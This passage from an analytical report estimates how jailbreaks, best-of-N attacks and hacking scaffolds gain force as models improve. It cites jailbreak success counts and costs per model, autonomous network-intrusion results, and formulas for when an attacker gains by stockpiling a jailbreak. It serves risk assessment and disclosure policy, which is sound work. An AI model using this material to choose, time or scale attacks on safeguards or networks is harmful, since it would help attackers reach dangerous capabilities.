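Even if the curve is right, it predicts failure only for attackers that don't improve. An attacker scoring 0.80 against a target scoring 0.85 would succeed about 20 per cent of the time, and so would an attacker scoring 0.85 against a target scoring 0.89. If open-weight models stay a roughly constant distance behind closed ones, an automated procedure could remain as effective from one generation to the next. Against a deployed model that doesn't change, it would become more effective as attackers improve. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model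 comes out.

Using a better general-purpose model as the attacker may also work better than keeping one trained to jailbreak a particular target, because such specialized attackers reportedly often do poorly against newer targets.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also use best-of-N jailbreaking, which takes no ingenuity. A program randomly varies a refused prompt many times and collects the model's answers until one is harmful. Earlier researchers found that the attack's success grows as a power law in the number of attempts. (The power law for many-shot jailbreaking concerned the number of examples inside a single prompt.) If the best-of-N relationship were exact, a developer could try an attack a hundred times and predict how well it would work with ten thousand attempts.

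The difficulty comes from averaging over requests. Suppose each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success for half of an attacker's requests and a 0.1 per cent chance for the other half. If attempts are independent, the attacker gets answers to about 46 per cent of the requests after five attempts, 55 per cent after a hundred and 82 per cent after a thousand. Nearly all the easy requests succeed within the first few attempts, so later gains come from the hard ones. If requests span many levels of difficulty, the curve can look like a power law over a wide range of attempts without being one.

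*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the share of requests that still fail shrinks faster than a fixed power law would predict. In this model, the power law's exponent rises slowly as attempts accumulate. Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 variations of each prompt, and it predicted the results at 10,000 well. If the model is right, a developer who fitted a fixed exponent to the first hundred attempts would underestimate how many requests a persistent attacker could get through.

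These experiments covered five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of them added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. An attacker can't do that on a commercial service, although the same pattern appeared when Biroli changed characters in the text instead. A company can also notice thousands of near-identical requests and close the account. The results don't support a precise forecast for frontier models.

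Repetition has one advantage over a clever prompt because it loses effectiveness gradually. If a successor model halves an already small chance of success per attempt, the attacker needs about twice as many attempts. If the price per attempt has also halved, the attack costs about the same as before.

### Old techniques on the models of 2026

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the broadest recent test of how well old techniques work on new models. They split known jailbreaks into 67 components, most from public sources, and combined these in new ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. In July 2026, the team tried them on the latest flagship models from four companies.

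The requests covered five fields, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one field. This standard is demanding, but a jailbreak that meets it for hacking might still fail for biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, gives the lower bound on cost for the two models that withstood the attacks.

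| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, against 6 per cent of the random ones. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular model. They did well in nearly the same fields as the random ones, so the expert had not uncovered new kinds of weakness. The advantage came from knowing which old components tend to work. That knowledge is more useful to an attacker than any one prompt, and it clearly still helped on two of the four models.

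The costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. The automatic graders missed about 24 per cent of the successes that human reviewers identified, while wrongly counting about 2 per cent of the failures as successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks may therefore be higher.

Newer models were not always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and it had more overall in the random search. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had none in any field, and neither did their successors. The number of universal jailbreaks depended much more on a model's developer than on which of these generations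 it belonged to.

Timm and colleagues credit the better results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic's classifiers are one such layer. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version cut jailbreak success from 86 per cent on an unguarded model to 4.4 per cent, but used 23.7 per cent more computing. Participants in a public challenge still found one universal jailbreak. Because the classifiers are a separate program, a gain of this size is hard to attribute to the model's own intelligence. Another company could build something similar for a weaker model or fail to build it for a stronger one.

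The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also apply only to fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out procedures that adapt to the target's answers, such as PAIR, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. They expect such procedures to work better against well-defended models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that followed testing work on GPT-5, Davies reported a 100 per cent success rate across frontier models, although dedicated engineering had made the attacks much harder. Davies's team had worked on the problem for two years, often with the developers. Its record doesn't cover Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is a good reason not to treat 1,500 failed combinations as proof that no jailbreak exists.

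Results from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, seem milder at first. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied known jailbreaks to 264 harmful requests, tested them on eight open-weight models and reported results for eleven attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent without a jailbreak to 18.65 per cent with one.

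The increase varied widely between models. For the three with 31 billion parameters or fewer, it was about 21 points. If all eight models count equally in the overall average, the five larger ones had an average increase of roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked. They may have been more robust, but they may also have failed to understand the altered requests, or refused them because the requests looked like jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues call the difference by size tentative, and eight models are too few to be sure of it.

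The average over attacks is also the wrong figure for judging an attacker who can choose, because that attacker needs only one jailbreak that still works and is easy to find, however many old ones have stopped working. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a large model too, and the three attacks that Struppek and colleagues selected each succeeded against it at least 98 per cent of the time.

### Which jailbreaks gain force

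Fixed jailbreak prompts lose effectiveness fastest, at least where developers track them. Jailbreaks that rely on tricking the model also tend to become less effective, but this depends more on the developer's safety work than on the model's ability, and in 2026 they still worked well on some of the most capable models. Automated procedures are the most likely to stay effective, because attackers can upgrade them and can often afford more attempts as prices fall.

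An attack is most likely to become more effective on stronger models when it uses an ability that developers are trying to improve. Many-shot jailbreaking became more effective in this way in 2024, before developers had defences aimed at it. A similar attack could appear whenever models acquire a new ability that safety training does not yet cover. The increase in effectiveness may be brief on a closed model, because its developer can respond, but it may be permanent on an open-weight model.

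A jailbreak that succeeds less often on a stronger model can still do more harm, because each success can give the attacker more capable help. Early jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse, which limited their use to an attacker. Timm and colleagues cite recent research showing that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable, and Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. Suppose PAIR's success rate fell from 95 per cent on GPT-4o to 25 per cent on GPT-5, as the two models' resistance scores suggest. Expected harm would still rise if the capability an attacker gained from each success grew more than about fourfold and use of the jailbreak stayed the same.

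Weakly guarded closed models limit that gain just as open-weight ones do. If Grok 4.5 can do a task as well as Claude Fable 5, an attacker can look for a $58 universal jailbreak for Grok instead.

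## Do scaffolds that draw out a model's abilities gain force as models improve?

Fine-tuning and jailbreaks make a model comply, but an attacker still has to get useful work out of it. A language model only produces text. It can describe how to search a network for weaknesses, but it needs other software, called a scaffold, to run the search, read the results and decide what to try next. The same scaffold usually works with many models, so an attacker can keep it and swap in a stronger model.

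### How a scaffold works

Most scaffolds run a model in a loop. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a command line and a file editor. The model writes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or uses up its budget, usually a limit on tokens. ReAct, a widely used simple scaffold, does little more than this.

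Tools also let a model check its own work. If its code fails, for example, it can use the error message to fix the code. On long tasks, the record of past actions outgrows the context window, so many scaffolds use compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary.

More elaborate scaffolds, such as Triframe from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, add planning. Before each action, one copy of the model considers strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one. An attacker can also run a whole task several times in parallel and keep whichever attempt succeeds. This suits hacking because it is usually obvious whether a break-in has worked.

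*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why such simple software helps a model that is already strong. A model that can carry out every step of a procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure at once, just as many people can do long division on paper but not in their heads. A bigger model, or one that reasons for longer before it answers, may not need the scaffold.

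### Multiplier or stopgap?

A scaffold might multiply whatever ability a model has, so that an old scaffold would become more dangerous with every new model. Or it might make up for a weakness that later training removes, and so become useless.

METR's 2024 guidelines for testing models separate "spurious" failures, such as submitting an answer without checking it, from "real" ones, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A little training or a better scaffold can fix a spurious failure. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix these failures themselves, so a scaffold that only corrects spurious failures should go out of date quickly.

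The two hypotheses can be reconciled. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins it, and a scaffold catches half of the model's mistakes. The error rates below are invented.

| Model's error rate per step | Success without the scaffold | Success with the scaffold | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.2 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 77.8% | 17.3 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 2.4 |

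The scaffold does the same job each time, but its benefit grows and then almost disappears as the model improves. On a task ten times as long, the best of these models would gain about 17 points from the scaffold. A scaffold that adds little on one task can therefore still be valuable on a harder one.

### GPT-4 and the withheld prompt

An early experiment on hacking seemed to support the multiplier hypothesis. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 publicly known software flaws that attackers can exploit until users install the fix. They tested ten models in the same 91-line ReAct scaffold. Given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, or 87 per cent. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none.

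The 87 per cent figure counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 40 per cent of the time and cost $3.52 on average, or about $8.80 per success. Without the public descriptions, GPT-4 had to find the flaws itself and exploited only one, even with five attempts at each.

Fang and colleagues' scaffold achieved nothing with nine models and a great deal with the tenth, GPT-4. This could mean that the scaffold multiplies a model's existing ability, so a model with none gains nothing. But they didn't test GPT-4 without the scaffold, and with only one successful model they couldn't measure how the benefit grows. They thought the other models were much worse at using tools, so the experiment may show a threshold below which a model can't use the scaffold's loop at all.

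Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing, and OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts. They withheld the scaffold's prompt, which was about 1,000 tokens long, but offered it on request. They described the rest of the design, and the ReAct software was already public. The prompt may have been worth withholding for a while, because they suspected it largely explained why their agent outperformed another team's. But a competent attacker could have written a substitute by trial and error.

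These results are now out of date. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the same group later built teams of agents that exploited previously unknown flaws. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since run a simple scaffold on much harder problems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) covers six hacking tasks that would each take a human expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a fairly low limit of 2.5 million tokens.

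Open-weight models, which scored zero in 2024, have also improved greatly. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. A basic loop is therefore far more dangerous today than when Fang and colleagues published, although the loop has hardly changed.

### Does a better scaffold still help?

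If a basic loop is enough, years of further work on scaffolds may add little. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing its own general-purpose scaffolds with commercial coding products. It ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in about half of its attempts.

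METR used bootstrapping to check whether the differences could be due to chance. It repeatedly drew random samples from its results, allowing repeats, and recalculated the time horizons for each sample. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, so the evidence favours neither. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5 per cent, which favours Triframe, but not strongly enough to rule out chance. These percentages are not success rates, and they don't measure the size of the difference, since a scaffold with a tiny but very consistent advantage could come out ahead in almost every sample.

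The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage. Their designers expected a person to check in regularly, but METR's tasks had no human user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more. METR's software for running the two products was still rough, and METR tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better. The token limit probably didn't hold back Claude Code, whose preliminary result barely changed when METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens.

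METR compared elaborate scaffolds with simpler or more general ones. Its results suggest that an attacker would gain little from a polished commercial scaffold on tasks of this kind. They don't show that a model could manage without any scaffold, because METR never removed the agent loop.

The choice of scaffold may matter more for cost than for capability. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two recent models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 coding tasks. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, though 50 tasks are too few to rule out a real difference of several points. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. With a difference that large, an attack that costs $400 with one scaffold might cost $10 with another,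 which would increase use even if both scaffolds improved the model's capability equally.

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that two weeks of work on a leading model's scaffold raised the model's success rate on AISI's own hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens to reach a 25 per cent success rate.

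### Evidence that the benefit shrinks, and that it doesn't

Results on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, suggest that scaffolds matter less for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores for the same models in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent of the problems, depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2 and 77.6 per cent. Scaffolds probably account for only part of the 4.4-point range in the Opus scores, because the lowest score came from the older model, Opus 4.

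AISI saw a similar narrowing on SWE-bench, where the advantage of the best outside scaffolds over a minimal one peaked at almost 40 per cent in late 2024 and then appeared to shrink. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the test had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the latest models. Before this apparent narrowing, a new model in a minimal scaffold had never matched the previous generation's best model in its best scaffold.

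A harder test produced different results. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on general research and file-handling tasks, after publicly registering a prediction that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold for three Claude models, in percentage points. It excludes runs that failed because of a faulty connection to Anthropic's service.

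| Model, from least to most capable | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

The prediction held on the easier tasks but not the harder ones. This fits the invented example, in which a scaffold stops helping once a model can do the task reliably but still helps with longer tasks. The benefit may have shrunk on SWE-bench partly because the newest models could already solve most of its problems.

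Starace's figures need some caution. If the faulty runs count as failures, Opus's 28-point gap falls to 14. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the others, so the gap isn't due only to planning. The gap varied by developer, and was only 4 to 6 points for GPT-5.5. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. Reasoning lets a model plan and check its work before it acts, which is much of what an elaborate scaffold does, so the scaffold could help less if an attacker leaves reasoning on.

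### Parts that age and parts that don't

Some parts of a scaffold go out of date sooner than others as models improve. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes one part that became unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that cleared the window. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the resets were no longer useful.

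Compaction became more useful instead. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43 per cent regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68 per cent and Opus 4.6 84. Apparently the later models wrote summaries good enough to benefit from larger budgets, and Sonnet 4.5 didn't. Some of the increase must also come from the later models being better at searching.

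Other parts of a scaffold fall in between. When Anthropic rebuilt a scaffold for writing whole applications, Opus 4.6 no longer needed it to divide the work into short stages, but a separate planning step still helped. A second copy of the model that tested the finished application helped only when the task was near the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do alone, and just added cost on easier tasks.

An elaborate scaffold can even hold a strong model back. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), switching to Claude Opus 4.7 raised the success rate on research tasks by 11.5 per cent with a minimal scaffold, but by only 6.1 per cent with the more structured Claude Code. An attacker with an old, complicated scaffold would probably do better by simplifying it.

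### Specialised tools for hacking

Incalmo, a hacking toolkit from Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University, is a dangerous scaffold that is partly going out of date. It turns a model's broad instructions into the specific commands needed to carry them out. In June 2025, Anthropic reported tests of six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Models using Incalmo fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more, but they failed almost completely without it. The networks had no active defences, and the designers had built some of the tools with these networks in mind, so an attacker would have had to adapt the toolkit for real targets.

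By January 2026, a newer model could sometimes succeed without Incalmo. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only standard security tools and tested it on a simulation of the 2017 Equifax breach, in which hackers stole the personal data of well over 100 million people. The model completed the attack in two of five trials. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had succeeded on the same network with Incalmo's help, but without it had stopped before finding any target. Much of what Incalmo had supplied was technical knowledge that the newer model already had.

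But on five of the nine networks in the later tests, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the Incalmo toolkit. The toolkit was becoming obsolete on the easier networks but still helped an attacker a great deal on the others. Stronger models have probably reduced that advantage since then, given the Astra models' results on Zero Energy.

### Longer runs

Newer models can also make better use of a larger computing budget. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described its tests with the security company Irregular. Recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Older models gained less from the extra budget in the same type of scaffold, so the difference probably comes from the models. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million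 tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost around $10 on average.

Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, increased the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14 hours is a rough estimate from a fitted trend, and it is longer than any task in the set as it stood in May. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research similarly found that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

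A loop that keeps a model working for hours becomes more effective as models improve, because a weak model soon loses track of what it has done or repeats a failed approach. But on a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computing seems to help most when a model can test its own work, as it can in hacking.

### When an old scaffold is still dangerous

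An old scaffold is most dangerous when it supplies something the model can't. Every model needs outside software to act on a computer, and any model may need help with a task too long for its context window. A specialised toolkit can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. A scaffold adds little to a newer model if it only corrects an older model's bad habit or breaks up work that the newer model can organise alone.

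However, a scaffold can make a new model very dangerous and still give attackers almost no new capability, because good general-purpose scaffolds are already free to download. An attacker needs some simple loop to hack a network, but would gain almost nothing if a researcher published another one today.

Having several scaffolds can be more useful than having only the best one. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds on the same model and the same software problems. The best solved 147 problems, while all five together solved 184. Some of the extra 37 may come from more attempts, since five runs of the best scaffold would probably also have solved more than 147. But only 52 problems were solved by every scaffold, so the scaffolds seem to lead the model to different solutions. An old scaffold with a poor average score could still solve a problem that a newer one misses.

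Scaffolds may also stay useful for longer on weaker models, including open-weight ones without working safeguards. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models automatically built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. On average, these raised its accuracy across four harmless reasoning tests from 49 per cent to about 76 per cent, and the best scaffold made it more accurate than the larger GPT-5.4 without one. If the same approach works for hacking, an attacker could ask a well-guarded model for a general-purpose scaffold, which looks like ordinary software, and then run an unguarded model inside it. Withholding a particular scaffold would do little to prevent this.

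A specialised toolkit is harder to replace, so withholding it could delay attackers for longer, but perhaps not by much. Anthropic reported that models almost always failed without the Incalmo toolkit, then reported just seven months later that a newer model could sometimes succeed without it.

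## How much harm does an estimate based on today's models leave out?

An estimate based on today's models leaves out the harm a technique could cause when used on later models. That harm depends on how long the technique keeps working and how much models improve in the meantime. Attackers can work this out too, and may save a good jailbreak for a stronger model.

A 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, expresses this choice as a formula. In the essay, "jailbreak" also covers scaffolds that split a harmful task among several agents.

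### When it pays to wait

Suppose an attacker has found one strong jailbreak and will use it once. The jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, so the chance that it still works halves every *h* months. Capability doubles every *τ* months, and the essay assumes that each doubling adds one unit of value for the attacker. If the jailbreak could earn $100 today, it could earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting *d* months is then

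*U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/τ)*

The best delay is easier to find with *L = h / ln 2*, the average time that a jailbreak with this half-life lasts. Each month of waiting costs the attacker a fraction 1/*L* of the expected value, because the jailbreak may stop working. The same month raises the value of a working jailbreak by a fraction 1/(*τ* + *d*), which shrinks as the wait gets longer. Waiting pays until the two are equal, when *τ* + *d* = *L*, so

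*best delay = max(0, L − τ)*

The essay uses about 4.3 months for *τ*. This figure comes from METR (2026), which found that the length of task leading models can handle (their time horizon) had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance the jailbreak still works by then | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 0 | about 100% | 1.0 |
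| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |

If a jailbreak has a half-life of six months, waiting raises its expected value to the attacker by only about 20 per cent, and many criminals would rather have the money now. Waiting nearly doubles the expected value if the half-life is twelve months, even though the jailbreak will probably have stopped working by then.

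The essay concludes that developers may be overestimating their safeguards because they see only the attacks that people are willing to reveal today. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks. It also predicts that skilled hackers who ignore today's models because they are too weak will take up jailbreaking later. Both ideas are plausible, but the essay offers no direct evidence for either.

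Records of real conversations can't settle how much harm an estimate based on today's models leaves out, because they don't include jailbreaks that nobody has used. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, and that their complexity stayed stable while models' replies became less toxic. The study suggests that human ingenuity has reached its limits, but the findings would also make sense if the best attackers were holding back.

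The formula also assumes that the attacker has only one jailbreak and can't easily replace it. Davies reported in December 2025 that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. But an attacker who can find a replacement in a day still has little reason to save the one they have. Saving a jailbreak makes more sense if it took months to develop, or if the attacker bought it and couldn't find another themselves.

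### Harm over a technique's whole life

Disclosure affects everyone who might use a technique, not just one attacker choosing the best moment. The essay doesn't calculate this total, but a simple extension of its formula can illustrate it. Suppose people use the technique at a constant rate until it stops working, and count one month of use on today's models as one unit of harm. Adding up the expected harm over all future months gives

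*total harm = L + L²/τ*

The term *L* is the total if models never improved, and *L²/τ* is the amount their improvement adds. The full total is therefore 1 + *L/τ* times an estimate that holds capability at today's level.

With *τ* at 4.3 months, this factor is about 2 for a half-life of three months, 3 for six months and 5 for twelve months. The estimate is furthest off for the techniques that last longest, because they still work when the strongest models arrive. A somewhat slower trend makes little difference, since the 165-day doubling time from METR's older method would lower the factor for a twelve-month half-life from 5 to about 4.2.

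The factor has no meaning for a technique that does no harm at all today, because the current estimate is zero and multiplying it by anything still gives zero. Suppose harm starts only after *s* months, when models cross some threshold, and then grows by one unit with each doubling. The total is

*total harm = 2^(−s/h) × L²/τ*

If the threshold is a year away, a technique with a twelve-month half-life has a 1 in 2 chance of lasting until then, while one with a three-month half-life has a 1 in 16 chance. If both last that long, the longer-lived technique also does 16 times as much harm, so its expected total harm is 128 times as large. Testing on today's models would give both techniques the same score.

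### How many extra users can a fix make up for?

Publishing a technique gives it more users but may also help developers fix the weakness sooner. Suppose publication multiplies the number of users by *k* and cuts the technique's half-life from twelve months to three. At the original rate of use, total harm would fall from about 87 units to 8.7, so publication would lower total harm if *k* is below about 10.

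An estimate that ignored capability growth would put the break-even at 4, because the technique's average life falls to a quarter. Growth raises the figure to 10 because an early fix prevents the later months of misuse, which would have done the most harm. Expecting stronger models can therefore be a reason to publish when publication leads to a faster fix.

The break-even depends heavily on how much faster the fix arrives.

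| Half-life after publication | Break-even *k* with capability growth | Break-even *k* without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 4 |
| 6 months | 3.3 | 2 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 months (no faster fix) | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, publishing a technique does harm if it leads even one more person to use it. Fine-tuning attacks on open-weight models belong in this row because nobody can fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

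The case for publication is strongest when the danger is still some way off. For a technique that stays harmless for another year, cutting the half-life from twelve months to three lowers total harm 128-fold, so publication would increase harm only if it multiplied the number of users by more than 128. Developers would have a year to fix the weakness before anyone could do harm with it. But this holds only if their fix also works on later models. A patch that blocks one wording on the current model might shorten the half-life very little.

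It is also uncertain how strongly publication pushes developers to act. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an early analysis of the costs and benefits of disclosing software flaws, found no good data showing that embarrassment makes vendors write more secure software, and it found some anecdotal evidence that vendors don't respond to embarrassment. If a private report to the developer would produce the same fix, it would cut the half-life without raising *k*.

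### If no attacker has the technique yet

A break-even of 10 is based on the assumption that attackers are already using the technique. If no attacker has it or would ever find it, withholding it leads to no misuse, and publishing it can only make things worse.

Most cases are probably somewhere in between. Suppose attackers have a constant chance *r* per month of finding the technique on their own, and once they do they use it at the original rate. The total harm from withholding it is then

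*(L + L²/τ) − (M + M²/τ), where 1/M = 1/L + r*

The amount subtracted is the harm that attackers would have done in the months before they found the technique themselves. As before, publication multiplies use by *k*, relative to use by only the attackers who would have found the technique themselves, and cuts the half-life from twelve months to three.

| Chance that attackers find it within a year | Break-even *k* |
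|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 7.0 |
| They already have it | 10 |

A researcher who discovers something obscure should therefore be much more reluctant to publish than one who writes up a trick already circulating on a forum. The break-even changes almost sixfold between a 5 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of rediscovery, and researchers have no good way to tell where in that range their discovery falls.

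### If harm doubles along with capability

The essay assumes that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value, but it acknowledges that this may be wrong in either direction. If harm itself doubles every *τ* months, the expected harm from a month's use after *t* months is 2^(*t/τ* − *t/h*). The total is

*total harm = hτ / ((τ − h) ln 2), if h is shorter than τ*

If *h* is equal to *τ* or longer, the total has no limit, because harm grows at least as fast as the chance of success falls. With *τ* at 4.3 months, a technique with a three-month half-life does about 14 units of harm in total, while one with a four-month half-life does about 83. A small error in measuring the half-life can therefore greatly change the forecast.

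Real harm has limits, because victims improve their defences and models may stop getting better at the task. An infinite total means that the answer depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. With a twelve-month half-life, the technique does about 24 units of harm in the first year, 106 in the first two years and 391 in the first three. Counting only the first year puts the break-even for publication at about 3, while counting all three years puts it at about 30.

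The harm from a technique could also level off. If the technique's value to attackers stops growing after one doubling, for instance because the model can already do everything they need, today's estimate is too low by at most a factor of 2, however long the technique lasts.

The time horizon is little help in deciding which of these is right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses success criteria that a computer can check. Models do worse on messier work, which includes breaking into a defended network. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. Also, a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much to a criminal.

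The doubling time is also becoming harder to update. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

### Do techniques have half-lives?

The best data on how long secret attack methods last come from ordinary software. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw for which the vendor hasn't released a fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits that one private group built between 2002 and 2016. They counted an exploit as dead once someone else publicly disclosed the flaw it used.

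Ablon and Bogart's survival analysis covered 127 exploits and allowed for those that were still secret when the study ended. Exploits stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. After comparing several curves, Ablon and Bogart chose one in which the risk of exposure stays constant over time, as a half-life assumes. Their average can be used to check how well this assumption fits.

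| Share of exploits dead | Time observed | Time predicted by a constant half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 50% | 5.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 75% | 9.5 years | 9.6 years |

The fit is good, except that exploits died somewhat faster than predicted in their first two years. Ablon and Bogart found no type of flaw or software that clearly lasted longer than the others, but too few exploits had died to rule out a difference.

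Jailbreaks on closed models almost certainly have a half-life shorter than five years, because developers replace a model every few months. A software flaw, by contrast, can stay in a program for years if nobody rewrites that part of the code. If jailbreaks did have a five-year half-life, an attacker would do best to wait almost seven years, and an estimate based on today's models would be about 21 times too low.

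The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits stopped working because vendors changed the code for other reasons, and fewer because someone else found the flaw. If new models break jailbreaks in the same way, the risk that a jailbreak stops working is highest at each release and lower in between. Capability also jumps at each release. With a half-life of six months and a new model every three months, a jailbreak would survive each release about 71 per cent of the time. The smooth formula gives roughly the right average but could be badly wrong about any particular month.

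A jailbreak is probably more likely than an exploit to be discovered through use. None of the exploit developers interviewed believed that a customer's use had exposed an exploit, though they rarely knew what customers did with it. An exploit runs on the victim's computer, where the software vendor may never see it, whereas every use of a jailbreak on a closed model passes through the model developer's servers. If heavier use leads to faster detection, the extra users who come with publication would shorten the jailbreak's half-life, and the break-even *k* would be higher than in the tables.

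### How often do people find the same thing?

Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the group's stockpile in the median year, and about 40 per cent over all 14 years. If attackers found a jailbreak on their own at the yearly rate, the break-even for publishing it would be only about 1.4, which is a strong argument for not publishing.

The yearly figure may be too low. An average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13 or 14 per cent of exploits die each year, more than twice the yearly figure. The two calculations covered different sets of exploits, and the yearly figure is a median, which gives little weight to the occasional year in which many died. The higher rate would raise the break-even to about 2.9.

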